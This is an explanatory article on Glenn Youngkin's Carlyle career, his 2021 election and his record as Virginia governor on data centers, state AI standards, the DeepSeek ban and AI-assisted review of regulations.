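# Glenn Youngkin: Carlyle executive, governor of Virginia, and his record on AI

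## Business career, the 2021 election and the return to investing

Glenn Youngkin is an American investor and Republican politician who was governor of Virginia from January 15, 2022 to January 17, 2026. Before that he spent 25 years at the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm in Washington, D.C., where he rose to co-chief executive. His record on artificial intelligence drew attention mostly because in March 2025 he vetoed HB 2094, a bill on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Only Colorado had enacted a law of similar breadth at the time. Youngkin also dealt with AI as governor of the state with the most data centers, and in his last year he used AI to review Virginia's regulations.

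### Carlyle

Youngkin earned degrees in mechanical engineering and managerial studies from Rice University in Houston in 1990. He then worked on mergers and corporate financing at the investment bank First Boston until 1992, when he left for Harvard Business School. He finished his MBA in 1994, spent about a year at the consulting firm McKinsey, and joined Carlyle in August 1995. Carlyle was then about eight years old and still small.

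A private equity firm raises money from pension funds and other large investors, usually borrows a good deal more, and uses it to buy companies, change how they operate and sell them some years later. The firm earns a management fee on the money it manages, plus a share of the profits, called carried interest. The changes may bring expansion, layoffs or both at the same company, which matters little to a fund's investors if the sale price is good but much more to a firm's executive who runs for office.

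Youngkin started on the Carlyle team that bought American companies, became a partner in 1999 and later led the London office. In Carlyle Group's *Glenn Youngkin Named Head of the Global Industrial Team*, Allan Holt, a senior colleague, credited him with the firm's investments in QinetiQ, a British defense technology company, and Petroplus, an oil refiner. In 2005 Youngkin took charge of industrial investments worldwide. Soon after, in one of his biggest deals, he handled Carlyle's part in the buyout of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan for more than $20 billion. Carlyle almost tripled its money in about five years, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Carlyle Boss Racked Up Bad Bets Before Switching to Politics* (2021).

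In April 2008 Carlyle's founders asked Youngkin to step back from deals and work on the firm's strategy, and after that he was mainly a manager. He chaired a seven-person operating committee that they created in 2009 to oversee daily business. When the chief financial officer quit in late 2010, Youngkin filled in until March 2011 and then became chief operating officer. He supervised Carlyle's stock market listing in 2012. By 2021 Bloomberg estimated his fortune at more than $500 million, most of it in Carlyle stock, while the Associated Press estimated it at over $300 million. Colleagues told Bloomberg that he was not a natural dealmaker but could absorb a huge amount of information and explain it clearly.

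His record as an investor is harder to judge. Youngkin became co-president in 2014 and sole president a year later, and he oversaw much of Carlyle's effort in those years to grow beyond buyouts. AlpInvest, which builds private equity portfolios for large clients, did well under Carlyle, and its assets grew 39% to $61 billion between 2011 and early 2021. Other purchases did badly. Carlyle paid $49 million for a firm that picked hedge funds for clients and shut it after about two years. It put $393 million into NGP, a Texas energy investor, and later paid another $61 million for a share of the profits of NGP's tenth fund, but by the end of 2020 it had collected no carried interest from NGP's funds. By then, Carlyle had also invested only $466 million of a $2.2 billion infrastructure fund.

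Youngkin's campaign responded to Bloomberg that no investment he had led as Carlyle's key person "ever lost money". Both accounts may be right, because the campaign was referring to deals Youngkin led himself, while Bloomberg mostly listed businesses he supervised.

In October 2017 Carlyle's founders, David Rubenstein, William Conway and Daniel D'Aniello, chose Youngkin and Kewsong Lee to succeed them as co-chief executives from January 1, 2018. Lee had joined in 2013 from Warburg Pincus, another private equity firm. The two men were to share responsibility for all of Carlyle, with Lee overseeing corporate private equity and credit, and Youngkin overseeing real estate, energy, infrastructure and investment solutions, the segment that includes AlpInvest (Carlyle Group, 2017).

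The arrangement lasted less than three years. On July 21, 2020, the firm announced that Youngkin would retire at the end of September and that Lee would run Carlyle alone. In Carlyle Group's *Glenn Youngkin to Retire as Co-CEO after 25 years* (2020), Youngkin said he wanted to work full time on "community and public service efforts". Three days later, Bloomberg's *Carlyle Co-CEO’s Abrupt Exit Caps a Long, Awkward Power Struggle* gave a quite different explanation. Current and former executives described a strained partnership in which Lee ran the firm's strongest businesses, needled Youngkin in front of others about the infrastructure group, and talked privately of getting out of several businesses that Youngkin ran. A year later, Bloomberg reported that Youngkin had told colleagues in 2020 that he felt he had little choice but to leave.

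Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Carlyle declined to comment on what they said. But the division of businesses they described appears in Carlyle's own 2017 announcement, and investment solutions brought in only a little over 5% of the firm's earnings in 2020. There is also evidence for the public service explanation. Before the founders promoted him, Youngkin had spent months meeting advisers and business leaders in Virginia to explore a move into politics, and in June 2020 he and his wife had founded a nonprofit to retrain unemployed Virginians. Most likely, he went into politics because of an older ambition, and the rivalry with Lee determined the timing. Lee's tenure ended abruptly in August 2022, when Fortune (2022) described the 2020 split as a "power tussle".

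### The 2021 election

Youngkin entered the governor's race in January 2021, little known outside party circles. Virginia Republicans chose their candidate that year at a convention instead of a primary. Delegates ranked the candidates at 39 voting sites on May 8, and the count two days later showed that Youngkin had beaten six rivals. He campaigned for the nomination mainly on "election integrity", and Michigan Public (2021) reported that he refused early on to say whether Joe Biden had been legitimately elected president. He later said the election had been fair.

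Youngkin paid for much of his campaign himself. Of the $21.8 million he raised from people in private equity, $20 million was his own money, according to Axios' *What Glenn Youngkin's win in Virginia means for private equity* (2021). His Democratic opponent, Terry McAuliffe, who had been governor from 2014 to 2018, had 45 donors from the industry who gave at least $10,000, while Youngkin had 25.

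Carlyle was both Youngkin's main credential and his main weakness. He told voters that he had spent decades building businesses and creating jobs, often without naming the firm, though in July he ran an advertisement about his time there. McAuliffe attacked what Carlyle had done with the companies it bought. In their first debate (National Review, 2021), he said that Carlyle had raised rents at mobile home parks, neglected old people in nursing homes, and thrown Youngkin out. Youngkin replied that McAuliffe was "very comfortable telling lies".

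Evidence supported some of the attack. An Associated Press investigation in The Republic (2021) reported that one retired resident's rent rose by more than 7%, then rose again, at a mobile home park in Sunnyvale, California, that Carlyle acquired in 2015. The reporters also used Labor Department data to count at least 1,300 American jobs that Carlyle companies had moved abroad under Youngkin's leadership. They found no allegation of illegal conduct. The campaign would not discuss particular deals but said Carlyle had created tens of thousands of jobs and funded the pensions of police officers and teachers. Neither side gave a figure for the net change in the number of Americans Carlyle's companies employed.

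McAuliffe had himself invested in Carlyle funds, including one that owned a car parts maker that sent nearly 300 jobs to Mexico. The Associated Press found that he had invested at least $690,000 between December 2007 and the end of 2016, but Axios' *McAuliffe bashes Youngkin on private equity despite his own investment history* (2021) dated his last investment to about 2005. Axios called McAuliffe's position hypocritical but noted that Youngkin had made decisions for the firm, which a small passive investor does not do.

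Schools probably counted for more in the election than Carlyle. At a debate in late September, Youngkin criticized McAuliffe for vetoing, as governor, a bill that would have made schools tell parents about sexually explicit teaching materials. McAuliffe defended the veto and said he didn't think "parents should be telling schools what they should teach". Youngkin ran hundreds of television advertisements on that remark, according to WHYY's *Youngkin wins Virginia governor’s race, jolting Democrats* (2021). On November 2 he won by 50.6% to 48.6%, a margin of 63,688 votes. Republicans had not won a statewide race in Virginia since 2009.

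Youngkin's 2021 campaign centered on the economy, education, public health and cultural issues. His best-known promises were to keep critical race theory out of public schools and to resist Covid-19 mandates. Technology, including AI, played very little part. The closest precursor to his later AI policy was a general promise of smaller government.

### What a Virginia governor can do

Virginia's constitution bars a governor from serving two terms in a row, so Youngkin had four years to carry out his agenda. A former governor may run again later, as McAuliffe did.

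A governor can act most quickly by executive order, a written instruction to state agencies that needs no vote of the legislature. Governors base these orders on Article V of the state constitution and on sections of the state code. Youngkin's Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, relied on both in *Executive Order 22* (2026), which created a task force on AI risks. A governor can use an order to direct how agencies buy and use AI, but an order alone cannot place new legal duties on private companies, and the next governor may withdraw it.

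Imposing new duties on companies requires a bill. Once both houses of the General Assembly have passed one, the governor can sign it, veto it, let it become law unsigned or send it back with proposed amendments. For bills that arrive in the last week of the session, as many of the contested ones do, the governor has 30 days after adjournment to decide. Legislators then return for a short reconvened session to consider the vetoes and amendments. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each house, while accepting the governor's amendments takes a simple majority in each. If legislators reject the amendments, the bill goes back to the governor in its original form, and a veto at that stage is final because the session is over.

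A governor can propose amending a bill to add a reenactment clause, which keeps it from taking effect unless the legislature passes it again in a later session. This lets the governor avoid a veto and, near the end of a single term, may leave the decision to someone else.

How useful these powers were to Youngkin depended on who controlled the legislature. In the 2022 and 2023 sessions, Republicans held the House of Delegates and Democrats held the Senate, so a bill needed some support from both parties to reach him. Democrats won the House in November 2023 and kept the Senate, so in 2024 and 2025 they could send him bills that most Republicans opposed, including AI bills. They held only 51 of 100 seats in the House and 21 of 40 in the Senate, too few to enact a bill over his veto, which takes 67 votes in the House and 27 in the Senate when every member is present. Democrats won a much larger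 House majority in November 2025, but the new legislature met only three days before he left office.

### Red Cell Partners

In July 2026, six months after his term ended, Youngkin returned to investing as a partner, chairman and board member of Red Cell Partners in McLean, Virginia. Red Cell is a venture studio, which means it starts companies and helps run them as well as investing in young companies founded by others. Grant Verstandig founded the firm in 2020 after selling his health technology company to UnitedHealth for $4 billion. Red Cell works in health care, cybersecurity and national security, according to its *Glenn Youngkin, 74th Governor of Virginia and former Carlyle Co-CEO*. The firm is tiny by Carlyle's standards, and its first fund raised $91.2 million.

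Several of its companies sell AI. Trase, which Verstandig also runs, builds agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. When Red Cell Partners launched Trase publicly in November 2025, Duke Health was using its agents and Trase had a contract with the Department of the Navy. Andesite sells AI to teams that monitor networks for attacks, and Evoke Security protects businesses' AI agents. DEFCON AI makes planning tools for military logistics. Red Cell also built Claros, whose products deliver power to the processors in AI data centers. Navitas Semiconductor agreed to buy Claros in August 2026 in a deal valued at about $232.8 million, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Navitas acquires Claros to 'break the power wall'*.

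While Youngkin was governor, Trase received part of its first $10.5 million from Virginia Venture Partners, the investment program of a nonprofit that works for a Virginia state innovation authority. The launch announcement does not mention him, and there is no public sign that he was involved in the investment. He vetoed HB 2094 about sixteen months before he joined Red Cell, so the job is poor evidence of his motives for the veto.

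Youngkin told Axios, in *Glenn Youngkin's private sector return*, that he expected his role at Red Cell to take one or two days a week. He is to help with the investors in its funds, business partners and government relations, which is useful at a firm whose companies sell to the military. He cited the investments that Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and Amazon had announced in Virginia during his term as examples of what he brought to the role. Red Cell Partners' *Glenn Youngkin* credits that term with a total of $157 billion in business investment. In August 2026 he also launched a policy group on education and school choice. ABC News (2026) described the group as a chance to raise his national profile before the 2028 presidential election, though he had told Axios that he had no team and was not organizing a big campaign.

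## Business investment, data centers and job training

Data centers account for a large part of the $157 billion in business investment that Youngkin claims for his term. These buildings full of servers run websites, email and, increasingly, AI. Northern Virginia was already the industry's biggest market. It had 13% of the world's data center capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC).

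### How Virginia recruits companies

The Virginia Economic Development Partnership, a state authority, negotiates with companies considering moving to Virginia or expanding there. The state can offer them a site ready to build on, training for new staff and, for the largest projects, a grant that the legislature must approve. Youngkin put record sums into preparing sites and presented his cuts to state regulations as another reason for companies to choose Virginia.

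In June 2025 Youngkin signed Executive Order 49, which made the Made in Virginia Investment Accelerator permanent. Under the program, state agencies for roads, environmental permits and the workforce work together to speed up projects that are worth more than $250 million and create 250 jobs, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Record $100 BILLION Capital Investment Commitments in Virginia* (2025). Many data centers would easily meet the investment requirement but create too few jobs to qualify. CleanArc promised 50 jobs with a $3 billion campus in Caroline County, and Vantage promised 50 with a $2 billion one in Stafford County. Virginia's main incentive for data centers is a tax exemption.

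### The data center tax exemption

Since 2010 Virginia has exempted equipment for large data centers from its retail sales and use tax. An operator first signs an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership that sets a minimum investment and a minimum number of new jobs. Data Center Frontier's *Virginia Updates Incentives to Land $35 Billion Data Center Buildout by AWS* put the investment threshold at $150 million. The operator and its tenants can then buy or lease servers, routers, cooling equipment, backup generators and the software needed to run them tax-free. Replacements also qualify, and operators typically replace servers after about five years. Building work, software sold separately and electricity do not qualify. The exemption is the same whether a server runs an AI model or stores email, so the state's figures don't show how much of it goes to AI.

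Operators report their spending to the state every year. The table combines figures from the Virginia Department of Taxation (2024) and its *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Virginia's fiscal year ends in June.

| Fiscal year | Total investment | Exempt purchases | Tax saved | Jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $13.8 billion | $9.4 billion | $673 million | 1,350 |
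| 2023 | $23.2 billion | $15.6 billion | $903 million | 792 |
| 2024 | $32.0 billion | $21.7 billion | $1.29 billion | 1,197 |
| 2025 | $48.6 billion | $33.2 billion | $1.94 billion | 1,610 |

The department did not check these numbers independently, and a few companies failed to report in the first two years. Still, the cost almost tripled in three years. Legislators expected the exemption to cost about $2.1 million a year when they created it, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank. It accounted for $2.7 billion of the $5.2 billion Virginia spent on economic incentives over the ten years to fiscal 2024, according to a JLARC review covered in Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). JLARC's ten-year total for the exemption is lower than the table's total for the last three of those years, probably because the department also counts lost local taxes.

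Whether the exemption pays for itself depends mostly on how many data centers would have come without it. The Virginia Department of Taxation and the Partnership estimated that the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025 would bring in $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, against $3.2 billion in tax forgone. Following JLARC, they assumed that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, which leaves Virginia with a gain of about $1.25 billion. That gain disappears if a quarter of the investment would have come anyway. JLARC's more recent work puts the share that depends on the exemption at 90% or higher, which supports the assumption. But only $1.7 billion of the projected revenue is state tax, so the state budget probably loses money while the counties with data centers gain.

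Youngkin's main change was to extend the exemption, which he did for Amazon. On January 20, 2023, he announced that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, planned to invest $35 billion in Virginia data centers by 2040 and create at least 1,000 jobs. In return, if the legislature approved, Amazon could get up to 15 more years of the exemption and a grant of up to $140 million for site work, infrastructure and training, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Amazon Web Services Plans to Invest $35 Billion in the Commonwealth* (2023). The exemption was due to expire in 2035, five years before Amazon planned to finish building, and Amazon had considered Maryland as an alternative. The exemption still ends in 2035 for most operators, but those that meet higher investment and job thresholds can now keep it until 2040 or 2050, according to the law firm Holland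 & Knight (2026).

Amazon's plan to invest $35 billion in new data centers in Virginia amounts to $35 million per promised job. Its second headquarters, which Virginia won in 2018, was promised to bring 25,000 jobs for $2.5 billion, or $100,000 per job. Barakat (2023), in *Amazon Web Services will invest $35B in new data centers in Virginia*, reported for the Associated Press that some residents had already protested about noise and environmental damage from Amazon's existing data centers.

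### Google's $9 billion

On August 27, 2025, Youngkin and Google's president, Ruth Porat, announced that Google would invest another $9 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure in Virginia by the end of 2026. Google would build a new data center in Chesterfield County, south of Richmond, and expand its sites in Loudoun and Prince William counties. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Google Investing $9 Billion Across Virginia* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) confirmed that Google was eligible for the exemption but gave no number of jobs.

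The project began well before Youngkin took office. A company called Peanut LLC first bought land for it in 2020, and the county did not name Google publicly until the announcement, WHRO (2025) reported. Google pays county property taxes on the site but no sales tax on the servers it puts there or their replacements. Nobody has published how much Google saves, because state law forbids releasing figures that would identify a company. In fiscal 2025, about 68% of data center investment went to exempt equipment, and operators saved just under 6 cents in tax on each dollar of that equipment. If Google's $9 billion follows the same pattern, the company would save roughly $360 million. Because of the confidentiality rule, the state's reports also will not show whether Google actually spent the $9 billion.

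### The $157 billion claim

In January 2026, in his last address to the legislature, Youngkin said Virginia had won "over $157 billion" in business investment, more than under the previous six administrations combined. That total is the amount companies said they would invest, whether or not they have done so. His article *The Great Virginia Renaissance* described a slightly earlier total as "economic development commitments".

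The comparison with earlier governors narrowly holds up. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership keeps a list of the projects each governor announces. *Northam's economic development claim largely holds up* (Fiske, 2022), a PolitiFact article, used this list to check a similar claim by Youngkin's predecessor, Ralph Northam. The totals for the six governors before Youngkin add up to $150.9 billion, including $81.4 billion under Northam. Youngkin's total is about 4% higher, but prices have risen much more than that since Northam left office, so the claim would almost certainly fail after adjusting for inflation.

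Announcements are also a poor guide to what companies build. The largest project announced under McAuliffe, a $2 billion paper plant, was never built, but Fiske found that the Partnership still counted it. And a governor may get credit for a deal that a predecessor started, as Northam did with Amazon's headquarters.

For data centers, at least, there is good evidence of actual spending, not just announcements. Operators reported investing almost $104 billion in the three fiscal years from July 2022 to June 2025. That figure is not directly comparable to the $157 billion, because it includes replacement equipment and probably projects from Northam's term.

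Data centers' share of the $157 billion is less clear. WVTF's *Youngkin doubts AI bubble* (2025) put their share of announced investment at 84%, but that seems to be the figure for a single year. *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, attributes the figure to JLARC and pairs it with one year's data center investment of $24 billion. Over the whole term, data centers account for at least $66 billion, or 42% of the total, based on five announcements: $35 billion from Amazon, $17 billion from the developer EdgeCore, $9 billion from Google, $3 billion from CleanArc and $2 billion from Vantage.

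Few permanent jobs came with that money. In his January address, *Governor Glenn Youngkin 2026 State of Commonwealth*, Youngkin (2026) counted 80,000 jobs "on the way" from all the commitments, plus 40,000 in construction. Northam's announcements promised about 103,600 jobs, and those of Jim Gilmore, governor from 1998 to 2002, almost 160,000. Youngkin's 80,000 may leave out jobs that companies had already filled, so his total could be higher. But he is unlikely to lead on jobs by nearly as much as he does on dollars. Terry Rephann, a regional economist at the University of Virginia, told Fiske that jobs were the more meaningful measure.

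Youngkin also said that nearly 270,000 more Virginians were working than when he took office. The state was still recovering from the pandemic at that time, and by his own account more slowly than almost any other, so some of that growth would have come under any governor. His labor secretary, Bryan Slater, was already citing more than 265,000 added jobs in February 2025. If the two figures are comparable, employment barely grew in Youngkin's last year, when the Trump administration laid off large numbers of federal workers, many of them in Virginia.

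Data centers probably softened the effect of the federal cuts. Jason El Koubi, who heads the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, wrote in December 2025 that Virginia was still gaining jobs overall despite the cuts, led by construction. JLARC estimated that the data center industry supports 74,000 jobs in the state, mostly through construction. A typical data center building employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and about 50 once it is running. Data center operators employed only about 9,400 people in fiscal 2025. Most of the jobs therefore depend on companies continuing to build. In November 2025, Youngkin dismissed worries that the AI boom driving the construction was a bubble.

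### Electricity and household bills

Virginia's electricity demand was flat from 2006 to 2020. In December 2024, the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission forecast that demand would double within ten years if growth were unconstrained, mainly because of data centers. The commission said that meeting even half of that demand would be difficult. If the state set aside its clean energy law, meeting half would require a large new gas plant about every two years for 15 years.

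JLARC found that data centers were paying their full share of the cost of electricity under current rates. But to supply future data centers, utilities would have to build power plants and lines that would otherwise be unnecessary, and other customers would bear some of the cost. JLARC estimated that a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. If the expected data centers never opened, or several closed, customers could also have to pay for unused plants. JLARC found less reason for concern about water use and air pollution. Most data centers used no more water than a large office building, and their diesel generators caused less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions.

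Youngkin's answer was to build more power plants. In a statement quoted in Henrico Citizen's *Legislative report*, he said Virginia could either use every energy source or "bend the knee to a green energy agenda" and give up its lead. In his final address, he called for more gas and nuclear power and for repeal of the clean energy law. He also said that data centers would pay their fair share, in some cases by generating their own power. JLARC's findings support him on what data centers paid in 2024, but they do not support the idea that more supply alone would protect households, because the cost of building that supply is one of the reasons bills would rise.

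JLARC had suggested putting data centers in a separate customer class with its own rates. Youngkin signed a 2025 law that told state regulators to examine how the two main utilities classify customers, and Virginia got a new rate class for large users that year. The budget that his successor, Spanberger, signed on June 30, 2026 kept the sales tax exemption, which the state Senate had wanted to repeal, but taxed data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax*. That is less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025.

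### HB 1601

Local opposition was mostly about noise and location. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, partly because some counties never classified them as industrial buildings. JLARC found that their constant low hum rarely violates noise ordinances, which counties wrote to address noise like parties and barking dogs, but that some neighbors say it harms their well-being.

HB 1601, a 2025 bill by Delegate Josh Thomas, a Democrat from Prince William County, would have required counties and cities to get a noise study from the developer before approving a new data center or other site that needs at least 100 megawatts of power. The study would have covered the effects on homes and schools within 500 feet. The locality could also have asked for a study of the effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest, and would still have made the final decision.

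On March 24, 2025, the day he vetoed HB 2094, Youngkin returned Thomas's noise study bill with two amendments. One made the study optional for localities and the other added a reenactment clause, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). There was a reasonable case for the first amendment, since JLARC had recommended giving localities clear authority to require noise studies, which is closer to Youngkin's version than to Thomas's. But the reenactment clause meant localities would gain nothing before 2026, when Youngkin was leaving office.

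The House rejected the amendments on April 2 by 85 votes to 11. A motion to enact the original bill without Youngkin's consent then got 51 votes to 44, short of the required two-thirds, and he vetoed the bill on May 2. In his veto message he called the bill "unnecessary red tape" that imposed one approach on every community, and said his amendments had "preserved the spirit of the bill". He pointed out that data centers provided 31% of Loudoun County's tax revenue. Thomas accused him of ignoring residents in favor of "rapid, unconstrained data center development". Senator Adam Ebbin, who sponsored the Senate version, told Cardinal News that industry representatives said they had not asked for the veto.

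The veto delayed the policy by a year. Thomas reintroduced the proposal in 2026 as HB 153, which became law that April, and Spanberger signed the Senate version, SB 94.

### Virginia Has Jobs and the AI Career Launch Pad

Youngkin started Virginia Has Jobs, a website that connects people with job openings, on February 24, 2025, as federal layoffs began to reach Virginia. He announced it with a package of help for federal workers that covered unemployment benefits, job fairs and training. The state had more than 250,000 open jobs, according to *Governor Glenn Youngkin Unveils "Virginia Has Jobs" Initiative* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025).

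On July 15 he added an AI section, the AI Career Launch Pad, which the state's workforce agency, Virginia Works, had developed with Google. Residents can apply there for a scholarship for either Google AI Essentials, an introductory course, or a Google Career Certificate in a field such as cybersecurity or data analytics. The site also lists bootcamps and degree programs at Virginia's colleges. Google agreed to pay for up to 10,000 people at a time, Diaz reported for the Associated Press in *Virginians to get free, low-cost AI certification in Google’s pact*. For comparison, about 20,400 Virginians were claiming continued unemployment benefits at the time.

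The state does not appear to have published how many people enrolled, finished a course or found work through the AI Career Launch Pad. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Unveils New “Virginia Has Jobs” AI Career Launch Pad* (2025) states that 70% of graduates of Google's certificate programs report a benefit such as a raise or a new job within six months. That figure is worldwide and self-reported, with no comparison group, so it gives little idea of what the courses did for laid-off federal workers in Virginia.

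## AI standards and AI review of regulations in state government

In September 2023, Youngkin issued Executive Directive 5, which began work on rules for the state's own use of AI. It assigned the work to the Office of Regulatory Management (ORM), which he had created in 2022 to review and reduce Virginia's regulations, and the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which writes and enforces technology standards for the executive branch. The two offices had to determine what state law already required of anyone using AI, what policies agencies needed, how to keep state systems secure, and how schools should teach AI and prevent its misuse, according to *Youngkin signs executive directive on AI with focus on four areas* (Barnabi, 2023).

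On January 18, 2024, Youngkin signed Executive Order 30, which put AI standards for state agencies into force and issued guidelines for schools and colleges. He also said he would use $600,000 from his proposed budget for pilot projects, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Center for Data Innovation noted that state officials had nine months to write standards for police and that a task force of experts would give advice.

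Among private companies, the order placed duties only on those that wanted to sell AI to the state. They had to let agencies examine their security practices and the results of any bias tests. Youngkin nevertheless relied on the order a year later when he vetoed HB 2094, a bill about private companies.

### How an agency gets an AI tool approved

*Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence by the Commonwealth* (2024), from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), requires an agency to first compare AI with other ways of doing the job and show, with a cost-benefit analysis, that AI is the best one. The agency then enters the tool in VITA's registry and states whether the AI will make decisions or only recommend them. The application describes the model's inputs, outputs, algorithms and data sets, according to the law firm Woods Rogers' *Overview of Virginia's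 AI Executive Order*.

The agency's own technology representative and its information security officer review the tool next. They must consider whether it could discriminate unlawfully, how closely people will supervise it and what guarantees the developer offers. If they approve, the application goes to VITA and the state's chief information officer, and then to the cabinet secretary responsible for the agency. The secretary of administration also reviews the ethical questions with the governor's chief counsel. VITA's power comes from its ability to reject a tool during this process, but the standards set no penalty for an agency that skips it.

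Agencies must tell the public when they use AI in decisions about people or businesses. The suggested wording is "This decision or output was generated by artificial intelligence", with a milder version for cases where AI only helped. If an AI system makes decisions about citizens, the agency must also explain how it used the AI, what part people played and how to appeal, if an appeal is possible. Agencies may give AI systems only the personal data they need, and may put confidential data only into private systems that outsiders cannot access.

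One rule bars agencies from using "unexplainable" AI for any decision or approval. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the legislature's technology commission, Palissery (2024) pointed out that even the developers of machine learning models do not know how the models choose which features of the data to rely on. Read literally, the rule would keep most modern AI, including chatbots, out of state decisions.

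Officials later claimed that Order 30 required a human to make every final decision. The January 2024 standards are looser. They include instructions for people to check AI's results for bias and unintended consequences, but also a disclaimer for AI-generated decisions.

One option Palissery gave legislators was to write VITA's policy into law, so that a later governor could not simply withdraw it. Earlier in 2024, a Senate version of a bill would have gone further by requiring public bodies to test AI systems for discrimination before and after adopting them, but the bill that passed only ordered a study.

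### Schools, police, pilots and the task force

The education guidelines cover Virginia's 131 school divisions and its public colleges. They encourage schools to use AI, warn about biased algorithms and state that AI can "never replace teachers". They leave much to local school boards. The superintendents' association, working with the state education department, later helped 75 school systems plan for generative AI, according to the Virginia AI Task Force's *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026). The state issued its police guidelines some months after the order, and local police departments may use them as a model but need not adopt them.

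By January 2026 state bodies were studying or using AI in more than 120 ways, including website translation, cybersecurity and processing claims. The task force did not separate uses in operation from those under study. The Department of Environmental Quality and the Department of Education ran pilots in which AI checked whether applications were complete. The *End of Administration Report* (2026) by the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) says such tools could save thousands of hours of staff time, but it gives no measured savings from either pilot. ORM also considered a chatbot to tell people which permits they needed. It worried that the chatbot might name only two permits to someone who needed three, and it ran out of time to test the idea.

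The task force had twelve members, among them an engineering professor, a former police officer and several fellows of think tanks that favor rapid technological progress. It first met on October 16, 2024, held three public meetings, and reported on January 14, 2026, three days before Youngkin left office. It advised regulating private companies lightly. Members argued that existing laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection already covered most misuse, and that legislators should identify a specific gap before passing new laws. They made some allowance for protecting children, and said people should know whether and how AI was used in a decision that affects them. ORM urged the next governor to keep the task force. Spanberger set up her own under *Executive Order 22*, to respond to risks that she said AI companies were "foisting" on Virginians.

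### The DeepSeek ban

On February 11, 2025, Youngkin banned DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, from state devices and networks. State employees had one day to delete it. He exempted public safety work and ordered the Virginia Information Technologies Agency to restrict access.

Youngkin took his stated reasons for the ban from outside researchers and press reports, which he listed in *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). The DeepSeek app contained code that could send users' login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States had banned. The iPhone version switched off a protection against sending unencrypted data. The security firm Wiz had found an exposed DeepSeek database with over a million lines of chat histories and other internal information. In tests by Cisco, the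 model did not block any harmful prompts. The Cisco result is the weakest reason to ban DeepSeek from state devices, because a chatbot that answers dangerous questions does not by itself expose state records.

The ban was less strict in practice than as written. The order forbade anyone to use DeepSeek's apps over state wireless networks, but it let bodies outside the executive agencies comply in ways that suited their systems. James Madison University told its staff to remove DeepSeek but did not block it on campus networks because it considered students exempt, according to *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (Bryan, 2025).

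### Executive Order 51 and Vulcan Technologies

Youngkin's most ambitious use of AI was in cutting regulations. On his first day as governor, he had told agencies to cut by 25% the regulatory requirements that state or federal law did not mandate. Andrew Wheeler, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, ran the Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) until March 2024, when his deputy, Reeve Bull, took over. On July 8, 2025, Youngkin announced that agencies had passed the target and raised it to 35%.

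Three days later he signed Executive Order 51. It called for a contractor's AI to scan every regulation and guidance document and required agencies to respond to the findings. Guidance documents explain regulations and are not supposed to add requirements. Virginia agencies must review their regulations every four years, and the order also directed them to use AI in reviews after December 31, 2025. They were to check whether a statute authorized each regulation, whether it duplicated or contradicted other law, how nearby states handled the same matter, and whether the text could be shorter, according to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*.

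The contractor was Vulcan Technologies, a startup that three recent Ivy League graduates had incorporated that April. Its three-month contract was worth $150,000. The chief executive, Tanner Jones, told Reason that the contract ran from May 1 to August 1, so the work began ten weeks before the order that officially launched it. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* gave the end of August as the end date. Jones also said Vulcan's bid was one-tenth that of the consulting firm Deloitte.

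Vulcan's tool, named Justinian after the emperor who rewrote Roman law, gathers Virginia's regulations, state and federal statutes, and court decisions in one database and breaks the texts into individual provisions. AI agents trace each regulatory provision to the statute behind it and determine whether the legislature wrote the requirement itself or left the matter to the agency. An agency can drop its own requirements but not those the legislature imposed. The tool then flags conflicts and redundancies and drafts possible changes. Another program watches for new laws and amendments and updates the database.

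Jones gave an illustration in Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations*. A statute sets a fine at $200, but the agency charges $300 because it is still following a repealed rule or statute. The tool would compare the fine with the current statute and report the difference. Vulcan did not say it had found such a case in Virginia.

Tracing a regulation to its legal basis is difficult. Each Virginia regulation cites at least one statute, but often leaves out others and almost never cites federal law. The tool therefore has to search all of state and federal law, which ORM found slow and prone to false positives.

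### What counts as streamlined

By January 2026 ORM put the total reduction at 35.70%, or 119,784 of 335,511 requirements. A requirement is anything a regulation requires or forbids people or businesses to do. "Streamlined" covers both removing a requirement, for which an agency got full credit, and loosening one, for which it got partial credit. For instance, when the cosmetology board cut training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it could count a third of the requirements involved.

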